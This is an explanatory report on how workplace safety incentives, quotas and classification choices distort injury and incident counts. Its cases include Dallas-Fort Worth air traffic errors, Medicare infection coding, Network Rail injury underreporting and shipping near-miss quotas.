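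Some of their other results suggest that prizes matter to some workers. One apprentice wrote that crews hid injuries to get a bonus at 100 days, though another thought prizes made people try harder to be safe. The survey also found 150 apprentices who knew of colleagues who had used private health insurance for a work injury. Of these apprentices, 55 said the colleagues wanted to avoid discipline or losing prizes, which the questionnaire combined into one reason, and 96 said that employers looked badly on workers who filed compensation claims, or might lay them off.

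Few other studies have tested whether prizes affect reporting. GAO searched for American research published between 2001 and 2011 and found six studies of safety incentives. Only two examined reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one of those two covered rate-based incentives. That study, by Brown and colleagues, surveyed nurses in two states and also relied on what people remembered about reporting at their workplaces. GAO concluded that there was little conclusive research either way.

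### Supervisors and safety climate

How a firm treats people who report injuries may affect reporting more than whether it offers a prize. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) surveyed 1,238 employees at 33 organisations and found that the way supervisors enforced safety predicted how much employees underreported accidents. Safety climate, the employees' shared view of how much the organisation prioritises safety, was a less consistent predictor. In three of the four studies GAO found on safety culture and reporting, workers were more likely to report injuries where the culture was good.

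Probst's laboratory at Washington State University distinguishes between workers not reporting injuries to their employer and employers not reporting them to the authorities. A prize for a crew can cause only the first problem, but a bonus for managers can cause both, because managers can discourage workers from reporting injuries and can also leave out or relabel the injuries that workers do report.

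A large university building project in Colorado shows that rewards for low injury counts can coexist with good reporting. The project rewarded both workers and supervisors, but it also penalised people for failing to report injuries and tried to remove hazards at the source. Lipscomb and colleagues describe many recorded minor injuries and very few serious ones. If the rewards had discouraged reporting, minor injuries should have been the first to disappear from the records.

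More recent research has not settled how much incentives contribute to underreporting. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, a 2024 study, states that many South Korean workplaces leave injuries unreported to escape punishment and keep insurance costs down, but it did not test incentive schemes.

### Evidence that rewards prevent injuries

A reward can reduce real accidents as well as reports of them. The Swedish telephone company Televerket tested a bonus for accident-free driving on about 900 of its drivers. Other groups of similar size received driver training, group discussions or a safety campaign, and a control group received nothing. The company compared accidents per distance driven in the two years before and after. The bonus, training and discussions each reduced accidents significantly, but the campaign did not. Drivers would struggle to hide serious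 damage to a company vehicle, so underreporting is a less likely explanation here than it would be for a fall in reported back pain. But the discussion groups, which received no bonus, had the largest fall in accident costs.

The evidence from Finnish farmers is more mixed. In July 1997 their accident insurer began to reduce a farmer's premium by 10 percent for each year without a claim, up to a maximum of 50 percent. The farmers were self-employed, so they had no manager to fear and no crew to disappoint. Rautiainen, Ledolter and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Premium Discount on Workers’ Compensation Claims in Agriculture in Finland*, analysed 132,134 injury claims from 1990 to 2003, allowing for seasonal patterns and other changes in policy. They estimated that the discount reduced claims by 10.2 percent overall, but not evenly:

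| Days of disability | Change in claim rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −16.3% |
| 1 to 6 | −14.1% |
| 7 to 13 | −19.5% |
| 14 to 29 | −8.4% |
| 30 to 89 | no significant change |
| 90 to 364 | no significant change |
| 365 or more | no significant change |

Rautiainen and colleagues reasoned that better safety would reduce claims at every level of severity, while underreporting would mainly reduce minor ones. Claims fell only for injuries with up to 30 lost days, which suggests underreporting. But a claim cost most farmers only about 50 to 100 euros in lost discounts, less than the compensation for an injury that kept them off work, so hiding such an injury would lose them money. The largest fall was also in claims with 7 to 13 lost days, whereas underreporting alone should have reduced claims with no lost days the most.

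Rautiainen and colleagues concluded that underreporting contributed to the fall but that the discount may also have prevented some injuries. The case for prevention depends on farmers having known what a claim would cost them. A farmer who overestimated the lost discount might have left even a ten-day injury unreported. But the discount could have prevented minor injuries without affecting severe ones, because they can have different causes. Minor injuries on these farms peaked in summer, while severe ones occurred throughout the year.

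Three of the six studies in GAO's review found that incentive programmes reduced injury rates, but none of the three measured how the programmes affected reporting. One of them, by Hinze, found that rewards for safe behaviour were associated with lower injury rates and that rewards for low injury counts had no effect. An earlier review, which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) commissioned in 1998, found that success stories about incentives relied on anecdotes and did not distinguish safer work from less reporting.

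*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of ways to prevent workplace accidents, found in searches that ended in 2015. Its results mostly agreed with earlier systematic reviews, except on how well economic incentives prevent accidents. Changes to equipment and the workplace, such as machine guards, reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them.

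### The insurers' objection

Great American Insurance Company has defended prize schemes by citing data on injuries that are hard to hide. Its lawyer, Lawrence Halprin, told a federal advisory committee that the insurer's clients had claims above $475,000 that were 59 percent below actuaries' estimates, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *Insurers to OSHA*. Halprin also said that the available data showed no pervasive, intentional underreporting in the United States.

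The company's subsidiary Strategic Comp encourages the employers it insures to hold prize draws. According to Safety News Alert, employers typically divide their workers into groups of 75 to 100. If nobody in a group loses a workday to injury during the month, all its members enter a draw for cash, which several winners usually share. One lost workday disqualifies the whole group. The insurer argues that the prizes are too small, and winning too unlikely, for anyone to care much about disqualification. Yet it also calls the draws a critical tool for improving safety. Both claims can be true only if the draws work mainly by calling attention to safety rather than through the money.

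The 59 percent figure is better evidence than a low recordable injury rate, because an employer can hardly conceal an injury that costs half a million dollars. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the prizes. An insurer can turn away dangerous firms, and careless firms may not want to join a demanding safety programme. Suppose actuaries expect 100 very expensive claims from average firms, and the insurer's clients have 41. If those clients would have had 50 without the programme because they were already more careful, the programme prevented 9 claims, or 18 percent of the 50. Prize draws are also just one part of the programme, so they may have prevented only some of those 9.

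A fairer test would track each client's expensive claims before and after it introduced the draws, and compare the change with that at similar clients that never used them. The test would need many clients, because such claims are rare. Even a good result would not show whether workers hid minor injuries.

Joseph Van Houten, a safety director at Johnson & Johnson who sat on the advisory committee, disagreed with Halprin. In Van Houten's experience, incentive programmes led to a jump in supposedly non-occupational injuries, because workers went to their own doctors instead of reporting that they had been hurt at work. He gave no figures, but the carpenters who knew of colleagues using private insurance described the same behaviour.

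### American rules on incentives

American regulators have changed their position on these schemes several times. In June 2011 OSHA banned rate-based incentives at sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. Officials in one region told GAO that almost 20 percent of their participating sites had incentives that broke the new rule.

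In a March 2012 memo, OSHA warned employers in general that taking away a reward because a worker reported an injury could count as unlawful discrimination. Federal law already prohibited employers from punishing workers for reporting injuries. If a reward was large enough to stop reasonable workers from reporting, the employer could also be breaking injury recordkeeping rules. According to Insurance Journal, OSHA's examples of problematic schemes included a prize draw limited to uninjured workers and a bonus for a team with no injuries. OSHA also objected to disciplining workers for reporting late when they had not realised at first that they were hurt. It recommended rewarding workers for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses.

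Some employers thought OSHA had banned incentives altogether, and a rule published in May 2016 added to the confusion. That October, the agency explained that employers could still run incentive schemes but could not withhold a cash prize or other substantial award because someone had reported an injury. Safety+Health's *Safety incentive programs* describes how OSHA relaxed this position in October 2018, under the first Trump administration. Employers could now withhold a prize or bonus after a reported injury if they had taken adequate precautions to ensure that workers felt free to report.

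The 2018 position allows that a prize may do little harm in a well-run firm, which is compatible with the carpenters' survey. But inspectors have to judge whether workers feel free to report, and a firm can train its staff and publish a policy against retaliation while its foremen still punish people who get hurt. In 2021 the Biden administration was reviewing the 2018 guidance, but it moved a planned rule on incentives and drug testing to its list of long-term actions, so no change was likely soon. In October 2024 the American Society of Safety Professionals was still advising employers on how to start an incentive programme, though it warned that poorly managed ones lead to underreporting (*Do You Need a Safety Incentive Program?*, 2024).

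## Reclassifying events so that they do not count

An injury that a worker reports promptly and honestly may still not count toward the target, because someone has to decide what kind of event it was. In the United States, a cut closed with adhesive strips instead of stitches counts as first aid, so it stays out of the recordable injury rate. If a company's target covers only injuries that make someone miss a day of work, a supervisor can keep a roofer's twisted ankle out of the count by giving the roofer a week of paperwork. When two planes fly too close together, an air traffic manager can blame the pilot instead of the controller. A hospital can record that a patient already had an infection on arrival.

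### Why categories invite this

Every count needs a cutoff, and the events on either side of it may be almost identical. Suppose a company counts injuries that keep people off work for more than three days. In one year, 8 workers are off for exactly four days and 20 for longer, so the count is 28. If supervisors bring the 8 back a day early on light duties, the count falls by 29 percent to 20, even though just as many people were hurt and they took only eight fewer days off in total.

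Relabelling an injury is also safer for a manager than hiding it. A manager caught concealing a broken wrist has no defence, but one who recorded a sprain as first aid can say it was a judgement call. Because the expected penalty is lower, prevention has to cost even less before it becomes the manager's better option.

A count can also end up too low without anyone lying. Suppose a manager has 100 doubtful cases a year, 50 of which belong in the count. A manager who gives the crew the benefit of the doubt might count only 30. Each decision could be defensible even though the total is 20 too low. Investigators can seldom prove dishonesty from a single file, so they need to compare the manager's decisions with how other people classify similar events, or with an independent record.

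### Controllers' errors at Dallas-Fort Worth

American air traffic controllers must usually keep aircraft near an airport at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. In the 2000s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, called it an operational error if a controller let the distance fall below 90 percent of the minimum. It called the event a pilot deviation if the pilot had broken the rules, and a non-event if the planes had kept the required distance. Managers at the facility where the event happened made the initial classification.

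At the radar facility that guides planes to and from Dallas-Fort Worth, managers wrongly cleared controllers of blame in 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008). They blamed pilots for 39 of these and recorded the other 23 as non-events. Fifteen were in the two most serious categories of error. In one recorded non-event, a controller cleared an airliner for take-off without noticing a regional jet two miles from landing on a parallel runway.

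The inspector general concluded that the managers had done this deliberately. Two told investigators that they saw it as their job to find a way not to blame the controller. The facility had three radar sensors, whose readings of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often used a sensor that showed enough separation instead of the one that supplied the controller's screen. They also closed cases on the grounds that pilots and controllers had coordinated beforehand, when recordings showed that the coordination came afterwards. Regional safety staff had warned the managers that some of the supposed pilot deviations were obvious controller errors.

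Managers at Dallas-Fort Worth also made such mistakes much more often than managers elsewhere. From March to July 2007, 8 of the 32 pilot deviations they declared were really controller errors, compared with 14 of 533 at similar facilities. Investigators checked recordings for only a sample of the cases at the other facilities, so they may have missed some controller errors there.

A follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), suggests that the first investigation had missed few misclassified events. Auditors examined 372 events at 13 other facilities and found three misclassified, two of them minor. They estimated that facilities in the rest of the country had misclassified between 1 and 7 controller errors as pilot deviations in all of fiscal year 2007. That estimate is hard to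 reconcile with the 14 that the first investigation found in less than five months of the same year, but Dallas-Fort Worth was exceptional by either figure.

The two managers replied that they had meant finding a way within the rules. The inspector general didn't accept this, because the errors were too obvious for experienced staff to miss, but acknowledged that the evidence of intent was circumstantial. The inspector general reasoned that if the managers had not acted deliberately, they had been negligent or incompetent.

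Their motive is less clear. AIN's *Washington Report* (2008) stated that managers received bonuses for low numbers of controller errors, but the inspector general found no evidence that pay had contributed. Raises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 targets. Only one target concerned these errors, and Dallas-Fort Worth was one of more than 125 such facilities, so its managers could hardly raise their own pay by improving its figures.

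They had other reasons to want a low count. Controllers who made errors could face retraining or removal from duty. In August 2007 the FAA also gave the facility a regional award based partly on its number of errors. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction over events that managers had misclassified.

This was the second scandal at the facility. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) described errors that managers never investigated, because supervisors took controllers' word for whether they had made one. The FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections but stopped them in June 2005. It then relied largely on remote checks and on the managers' own assessment, in which they gave themselves 100 percent for compliance. By then the managers were investigating suspected errors, as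 the FAA had demanded, but misclassifying the results.

### What automatic detection did to the counts

Software at high-altitude control centres had long flagged planes that came too close together, but facilities nearer airports relied on controllers to report their own errors. After the second investigation, the FAA introduced similar software at these facilities, along with a way for controllers to report mistakes without punishment. In January 2012, it moved the investigation of these events from individual facilities to three regional offices.

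Recorded controller errors rose from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010, and from 84 to 143 at Dallas-Fort Worth. The FAA attributed the rise mostly to better reporting. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) disputed that explanation because errors had also risen by 39 percent, from 353 to 489, at the high-altitude centres, which had used automatic detection for years. This suggests that some of the increase was real.

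Another 147 of the additional errors were landings in Southern California. Planes there had permission to land closer together than normal until safety officials withdrew that permission and reclassified the landings as errors. These landings and the increase at the high-altitude centres account for 283 of the 653 additional errors. That leaves a little over half for better reporting and any real increase elsewhere.

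Reclassification could also lower the count. In August 2011 controllers at Charlotte, North Carolina, cleared 157 take-offs and landings on a runway while part of a disabled airliner was inside its protected area. The FAA first recorded these as runway incursions, then reclassified them as non-events because senior officials judged that safety had not been compromised. Without that change, the national count for 2011 would have risen by about 9 percent instead of staying almost level at 1,895.

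In fiscal year 2012 the published count jumped to 4,394, which the FAA attributed to automatic recording (Bellamy, 2013). The 2011 figure covered only errors by controllers, while the FAA described the 2012 figure as losses of separation, a category that can also include pilots' mistakes, so the increase does not show that controllers had been hiding more than half their errors. Officials called comparisons with earlier years misleading, according to WTVR (2013), and rated only 41 of the 4,394 events as high risk.

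Automatic detection still required a cutoff for which alerts to investigate. At the time of the 2013 audit, FAA staff investigated an alert only if the planes had kept less than 70 percent of the required distance. The regional offices had 16 investigators, and the FAA expected reviewing the alerts from every facility that had the software to add 600 to 900 reports a day.

### Infections recorded as present on admission

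Medicare, the American public insurance programme, pays hospitals more for patients with certain complications. To encourage better care, it no longer pays extra for some conditions acquired in hospital, and it penalises hospitals for infections acquired there. It cannot observe those infections directly, so it relies on a code in the hospital's claim for whether the patient had the condition on arrival. Bastani, Goh and Bayati point out in *Evidence of Strategic Behavior in Medicare Claims Reporting* that the policy assumes hospitals use this code correctly even though they can lose money by doing so.

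It can be hard to tell whether an infection began before admission. One that appears on a patient's second day may have, and the person who assigns the code works from a doctor's notes, which may not show when it began. A high number of infections coded as present on admission could also mean that a hospital treats frail patients. In an earlier working paper, *Evidence of Strategic Upcoding in Medicare Claims Data*, Bastani and colleagues used differences between state laws to separate these explanations.

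Some states have stricter rules than others for reporting harmful events in hospitals. Strict rules should make hospitals code infections more carefully, because a false code is more likely to conflict with another record. But the rules should not change how many patients are already infected when they arrive.

Suppose two states have identical patients and equally good hospitals. In both, 20 of every 1,000 patients arrive with an infection and another 10 catch one in hospital. Hospitals in the lenient state relabel 4 of those 10:

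| | Coded as present on admission | Coded as acquired in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Strict state | 20 | 10 |
| Lenient state | 24 | 6 |

Frailer patients would tend to raise both of the lenient state's figures, and better care would lower the second without raising the first. Relabelling raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount.

More testing on arrival could produce the same pattern without any miscoding, since a hospital that tests everyone will find infections that other hospitals discover days later. States may also have adopted strict rules because their infection rates were unusual. Bastani and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which here are factors that make a state more likely to have strict rules but have no other connection with infections or how hospitals code them. Researchers can then estimate the rules' effect from the differences in rules that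 these factors produce. The estimate will be wrong if a factor affects infections in some other way, which the data cannot fully rule out.

The two infection rates were inconsistent in a way that strongly suggested relabelling. The published version of the research, *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, estimates that about 10,000 of the roughly 60,000 infections that Medicare paid for each year as present on admission were actually caught in hospital. The relabelling cost Medicare about $200 million a year.

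The estimate does not show how many of those codes were deliberately false. The published paper defines upcoding as misreporting that benefits the hospital, "possibly unintentionally", and its title drops the word "strategic", which both working papers had used. Someone who finds a doctor's notes ambiguous and knows what each code pays may favour the better-paid one without recording anything they know to be false. The estimate is also a total for many hospitals, so it cannot be used to identify the false claims or the hospitals that made them.

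### Injuries at Network Rail

Network Rail owns and maintains most of Britain's railway tracks and signals. In the 2000s British regulations required employers to report major injuries, such as most fractures, and injuries that left workers unable to do their full range of normal duties for more than three consecutive days. The railway industry calls the second kind lost-time injuries, even when the worker doesn't miss a day, as when a track worker with a bad ankle spends a week answering phones.

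RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, describes the pressure to keep these injuries out of the count in its *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011). Network Rail set yearly targets for the accident rate and gave certificates, fleeces and mugs to teams that went 365 days without a reportable injury. It also ranked its maintenance units in a league table. In 2009–10 a unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury, but an average-sized unit lost another 4,300 if the injury meant losing a 365-day certificate. Managers of the bottom ten units had to explain themselves to a director.

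Contractors were afraid of losing work. In 2006 Network Rail had barred the contractor Carillion from bidding for new work because of its safety record. Some people in the industry thought Carillion had been punished partly for reporting honestly. Contractors could also lose money directly. Four track-renewal companies shared a payment that reached £1 million in some years, and the accident rate made up 6 percent of the score that decided their shares. One person told RSSB that a single reportable accident had cut a contractor's bonus by 10 to 15 percent.

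An injured worker's manager reported the injury, and a central team entered it in a national database. The form recorded how many days the worker had lost, and the database treated the injury as reportable if the number was more than three. The form did not record whether a worker who had come back could do the normal job. Injuries followed by light duties could therefore be left out of the count even if everyone filled in the form honestly.

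The Office of Rail Regulation noticed the problem by comparing lost-time injuries with major ones. The ratio had fallen from about 3 to 1 to about 1 to 1 in the national database. The figures below include corrections that Network Rail made later:

| Year | Lost-time injuries per major injury, maintenance | Lost-time injuries per major injury, infrastructure projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
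| 2006–07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007–08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008–09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009–10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Part of 2010–11, after new guidance | 2.9 | 2.5 |

RSSB assumed that this kind of work truly produced between 2.7 and 3 lost-time injuries for every major one. On that basis, the two divisions had failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries over five years, or 37 to 42 percent of the true number. Construction firms reported a ratio of only about 2, which would roughly halve the estimate. RSSB thought that ratio was too low because those firms probably underreported as well.

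In mid-2010, Network Rail reminded managers and contractors what they had to report. In the six four-week periods that followed, they classified 82 of 801 minor injuries as reportable, compared with 32 of 835 in the same part of the previous year. About as many minor injuries reached the database as before, so the increase came from managers and contractors classifying more of them as reportable, not from workers reporting more injuries. The company's directors had attributed the earlier figures to better gloves and a ban on Stanley knives for jobs such as stripping cables. Those measures could have prevented minor injuries without affecting major ones, but they cannot explain such a sudden increase in reportable injuries.

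Network Rail also went back through five years of records, but its corrections added only 76 lost-time injuries overall. The files often contained too little information, and it was too late to ask the people involved. Most of the missing 500 to 600 injuries are therefore inferred from the ratio rather than from individual cases.

The company blamed misunderstandings and poor checking between databases. Some managers had not realised that light duties counted, or had wrongly left out injuries because the worker already had a bad back or knee. RSSB agreed that such mistakes had happened but concluded that most of the underreporting was deliberate. Some injured staff received money to return on light duties so that nobody would record a lost-time injury, and some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting these injuries. RSSB based its conclusion mainly on 81 interviews and 36 contacts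 through a confidential reporting line, which it acknowledged were not statistically representative. The conclusion also covered workers who had never reported their injuries, so it does not show that most of the misclassification was deliberate.

SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) reports that the trade union Unite had strongly criticised Network Rail for paying seven directors bonuses based partly on safety. RSSB found no evidence that directors had ordered anyone to misreport injuries, and did not believe that the indirect link between injury figures and bonuses had been a significant cause of the misreporting. The company's pay committee had already cut the directors' 2009–10 bonuses by a fifth, mainly because of workers' deaths. Correcting the lost-time injury count would have raised the company's measure of overall harm to workers by only about 5.5 percent.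 Network Rail (2011) promised to use the findings in a new safety plan and to establish a more open culture.

### Conditions that make relabelling easy

The people who classified events in these cases worked for organisations that benefited from a low count. Hospitals and railway contractors could lose money over a high count, but investigators did not find that pay was a major cause at Dallas-Fort Worth or within Network Rail itself. Managers at both faced pressures that would have remained without a bonus. At Dallas-Fort Worth, the manager who checked classifications reported to two managers who wanted few errors and who wrote that manager's performance review. At Network Rail, the injured worker's team manager had to travel to London to see a director after every reportable accident. These meetings were apparently group discussions about safety, but the managers expected a reprimand.

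Vague boundaries make it easier for managers to classify events in their own favour. Managers can reasonably disagree about whether a track worker with a sore back could have done the full range of normal duties, or whether an infection began before admission. The separation rule at Dallas-Fort Worth was much more precise, but managers could still classify events in their own favour by choosing which radar reading to apply it to.

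The third condition is that no independent person checks the record against a second one. Medicare has only the hospital's claim unless a state collects its own reports. Radar facilities near airports normally kept their recordings for only 45 days, so an investigator who arrived later could not check what had happened. On the railways, contractors' files provided a second record, but nobody routinely compared them with the national database. RSSB and a group of contractors had found that only a third of 3,316 incidents in eight contractors' files were in the database, though most of the rest should have been.

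Even a limited check can lead facilities to identify more errors. Radar facilities near airports had to review two hours of their own recordings every month, and in one six-month period these reviews found no controller errors. The FAA then stopped warning facilities when headquarters would audit the same data. In the next three months, the facilities found ten errors and three smaller losses of separation.

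## Quotas for near-miss reports

Many companies set a quota for near-miss reports because they are suspicious of a ship or building site that reports none. A count of zero may only mean that nobody looked, which is probably why radar facilities found no errors in six months of their own recordings. Crews can fill a quota with invented or trivial reports, and there is little evidence that quotas prevent accidents.

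### Who asks for more reports

Many safety managers still accept the old idea that minor and serious events occur in fixed proportions. *Safety Management and "Paperwork"* (Lamvik, Bye and Torvatn) reports that North Sea oil workers must know the official figure, 600 minor incidents for every serious one, to get the safety certificate they need. *Near-Miss Reporting* (Williamsen, 2013) suggests that a site should receive about 50 near-miss reports for every minor injury. By that standard, a site with two minor injuries and ten near-miss reports is about 90 reports short, which makes a quota seem like the obvious remedy.

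Lamvik and colleagues reject the idea that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes. If a nut falls from a drilling derrick and a bolt follows, something heavier may be coming loose. But a cut finger is seldom a sign of a larger danger, and a worker can have many such cuts over a career without being in a serious accident.

Shipping companies also have to satisfy regulators and customers. *Reporting Hazardous Occurrences* (Kristić and colleagues, 2025) explains that an international code in force since 1998 obliges shipping companies to run safety management systems, which require crews to report hazardous occurrences, including near misses. *Nearmiss Reporting as Seen from Seafarers' Perspective* (2021) found that seafarers still don't report some of the near misses they see. According to Bhattacharya, many of the big oil companies expect 2 to 4 near-miss reports a month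 from a tanker and treat the number as a measure of the ship's performance.

Few people in the industry seem able to explain the required number of near-miss reports. Andersen (2018), in *A Field Study in Shipping*, interviewed ten captains, shipowners' representatives, officials and others, and described the target as a ritual with an unclear purpose. Captains and owners questioned it, but safety managers had not raised this with the oil companies. Bhattacharya recounts a meeting at which a shipping company's managers told Andersen that more near-miss reports meant safer ships. Andersen proposed doubling the required number to make the ships twice as safe, and nobody answered. The interviewees thought the ritual made crews more aware of unsafe behaviour, but ten interviews cannot show whether it did.

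### A fleet that quadrupled its hazard reports

Bhattacharya had three years of records from a shipping company whose managers were also convinced that more reports meant fewer incidents. In 2017, the company raised its monthly hazard quota from 30 reports per ship to 40 and added a cash incentive for the ship that reported the most hazards. It defined an incident as any uncontrolled event that hurt someone, caused pollution, damaged property or lost the company money.

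| Year | Ships | Hazard reports per ship | Near-miss reports per ship | Incidents per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 57 | 222 | 28 | 5.6 |
| 2016 | 60 | 518 | 30 | 5.2 |
| 2017 | 58 | 971 | 31.8 | 3.6 |

The quota alone does not explain the rise in hazard reports. It was 30 a month, or 360 a year, in both 2015 and 2016, but the average ship fell well short of it in the first year and far exceeded it in the second. In 2017 the quota rose to 40 a month, or 480 a year, and the average ship filed about twice that many. The prize probably contributed, because a crew that had already met the quota could still win by filing more.

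The number of near-miss reports hardly changed. The company's quota was two or three a month, or 24 to 36 a year, and the average stayed within that range throughout. Near-miss reports should have risen along with hazard reports if crews had become much better at noticing danger, and eventually fallen if crews had been removing the hazards that cause near misses. The two effects could have cancelled out, but a simpler explanation is that many crews reported about as many near misses as the company asked for.

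A crew can meet a quota for hazard reports even when few of its members take part. Bhattacharya picked a month at random from one ship's hazard log and found that a deck cadet, possibly with only a few months at sea, had reported all of the deck department's nearly 40 hazards. None of the senior officers had reported any. This was one month on one ship, so other crews may have shared the work more evenly.

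The company also made limited use of the near-miss reports it collected. Each quarter it sent the whole fleet 8 to 10 that it considered meaningful. Its ships were filing about 460 a quarter in 2017, so only about 2 percent reached other crews this way.

The ships with the most hazard reports did not consistently have fewer incidents. The ship that reported the most in 2017 filed 2,279 reports, more than six a day, and had three incidents. The ship with the second most filed 1,898 and had five incidents, up from 77 reports and two incidents in 2015. The three ships with no incidents in 2017 averaged 812 hazard reports, below the fleet average.

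### What the correlations can show

Bhattacharya then compared the ships with one another within each year. A correlation of 1 means that two counts rise together along a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

| Correlation between | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reports and near-miss reports | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
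| Hazard reports and incidents | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Near-miss reports and incidents | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.18 |

Only the correlations in the top row are statistically significant. Bhattacharya considers them a bad sign, since ships with more hazards also had more near misses. But conscientious crews may simply file more reports of both kinds. The correlation also weakened as hazard reports multiplied, as one would expect if crews filed more and more of those reports to meet the quota or win the prize.

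Bhattacharya concludes that quotas increase reporting but do not reduce near misses or incidents. The data are too weak to rule out an effect on incidents, which fell by about a third per ship between 2015 and 2017. Bhattacharya tentatively attributes this fall to the company replacing eight older ships with five newer ones. However, the fleet had about 100 fewer incidents in 2017 than in 2016. For the replacements alone to explain that drop, the eight old ships would have had to average more than 12 incidents each in 2016, over twice the fleet's average, even if the new ships had none. Something else probably contributed. Crews may have removed more hazards or reported fewer minor incidents.

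Comparing ships within a single year also cannot show whether reports prevent later incidents. After a fire on board, a captain may order the crew to report every hazard they find. The ship would have more incidents and more reports that year, even if those reports prevented another fire. A better test would compare each ship's reports in one year with its incidents in the next.

The sample was also small. With 50 ships, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.28 in either direction to be statistically significant. The correlation of −0.18 between near-miss reports and incidents in 2017 is compatible with a true value from −0.44 to 0.10. So reporting more near misses could be associated with noticeably fewer incidents, or slightly more.

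Each year's sample had 50 ships because Bhattacharya removed between 7 and 10 outliers a year to make the figures suitable for the statistical test. Ships with extreme figures may be the most informative. One ship had 16 incidents in 2015, nearly three times the average, and a study of what prevents incidents needs ships like that. Bhattacharya could have kept every ship by comparing their ranks instead of their raw figures.

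### Coffee spills among the warnings

Some offshore companies have required a fixed number of reports every week, shift or month. Lamvik and colleagues write that they have seen many examples of workers inventing hazards to fill such quotas, but give no number. In the industry's databases, they also found reports of spilled coffee, rotten fruit and a lack of beef for dinner on Wednesdays, alongside blocked emergency exits and injuries that needed medical treatment.

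They offer three possible reasons for the trivial reports. Workers may think that spilled coffee matters, they may need another report to meet the quota, or they may be testing whether managers who ask for every incident mean it. Some managers feel obliged to treat a complaint about dinner as seriously as a near miss, to show that they meant it. A company cannot tell from the reports alone which reason is most common, but it could learn more by checking whether trivial reports became more frequent after it introduced a quota, or whether they cluster at the end of the month.

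Large numbers of minor reports can hide important ones, whatever the reason for them. At one Norwegian offshore company, workers filed more than 20 reports about the same piece of equipment. Each was considered minor and so received little attention, and nobody acted because nobody had read the reports together.

Reporting also takes up managers' time. Lamvik and colleagues surveyed 187 managers on nine North Sea installations, and 34 percent said that following up safety reports seriously obstructed their operational work. More complained about e-mail (58 percent) and regular meetings (49 percent), so a quota would be only a small part of the problem. The researchers wanted managers to spend more time outside the office, where they could correct problems as they arose. Norwegian industry guidance, Samarbeid for Sikkerhet's *Recommendation 037E 2025 Reporting of hazardous conditions* (2025),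 similarly promotes a culture in which anyone who sees a hazard acts immediately, if they can do so safely.

A quota also leaves crews free to choose which events to report. Earlier studies that Bhattacharya cites found that seafarers mostly reported technical faults, injuries and mistakes they had already corrected, and avoided reporting events that might look like professional failures. An officer who needs two more near misses by Friday can report a leaking valve and a frayed rope, and omit a navigational error that nearly ran the ship aground.

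### Forms completed without looking

Some employers set quotas for observations instead. An employee watches a colleague work, records on a form what the colleague does safely or unsafely, and discusses it with them. Filling in the form without watching anyone is called pencil whipping. In *Does a Quota a Day Keep the (Safety) Doctor Away*, Young, Bellflowers and colleagues predict that the number of unsafe acts on the forms will vary less when employers impose quotas. They expect this because people who invent their answers tend to write the same thing each time. Their poster describes how they plan to test the prediction but gives no results.

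The same idea could help a shipping company check its near-miss reports. Ships in Bhattacharya's study reported an average of 2.65 near misses a month in 2017. If near misses happened at random at that rate and crews reported all of them, a ship would report none or one in about a quarter of months, and five or more in about an eighth. A crew that reports two or three every month is probably adjusting its reports to fit the quota. The yearly totals in the study do not look that uniform, and some crews clearly reported more than the quota required. Ten of the ships that had three incidents in 2017 reported between 23 and 48 near misses each, a range at least as wide as chance would produce.

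Workers can also falsify safety forms without a quota. Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its owner, Transocean, had commissioned a survey of the crew. Workers said they often entered false data in the rig's observation system because nearly everyone thought the system was counterproductive, according to the World Socialist Web Site's (2010) summary of a New York Times report. Only about half of those interviewed felt they could report risky actions without reprisal. The account does not mention a quota, and a quota would not have removed either problem.

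Having more observers may not be better either. *Behavior-based safety 2022* describes a Cambridge University study of over 1.3 million observations at 88 companies, all clients of the safety consultancy DEKRA. Companies with a limited number of dedicated observers did better than those that encouraged everyone to take part. But the companies chose their own approach, so those with dedicated observers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they spent on training.

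### A safety card, enforced and then banned

*Should We Cut the Cards* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) describes a trial at an Australian construction project where a safety form was enforced and then forbidden. Before starting a task, workers use the form, a card often called a Take 5, to list the hazards and the precautions they will take. Employers set targets for these cards similar to those for near-miss reports. The project had 30 to 40 workers on site each day. Under a strict reading of the rules, they should have completed more than 2,000 cards a month, but they were handing in about 100.

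After watching the site for three months, the researchers had its managers change the policy in stages:

| Policy | Average cards per day |
|---|---|
| Three cards per worker per day, enforced for two weeks | 101 |
| Optional | 8.7 |
| Banned | 0 |
| Optional again | 11.0 |

Enforcement got workers to fill in the cards, but without the thinking that the cards were supposed to prompt. Most often, workers filled them in before they reached their work area. One worker had completed an entire booklet in advance, and cards with future dates lay around the canteen. Sometimes one person filled in the cards for a whole group while the others started work. Workers listed precautions that they did not take and left out some that they did. During the whole project, the researchers never saw anybody change a plan because of a card.

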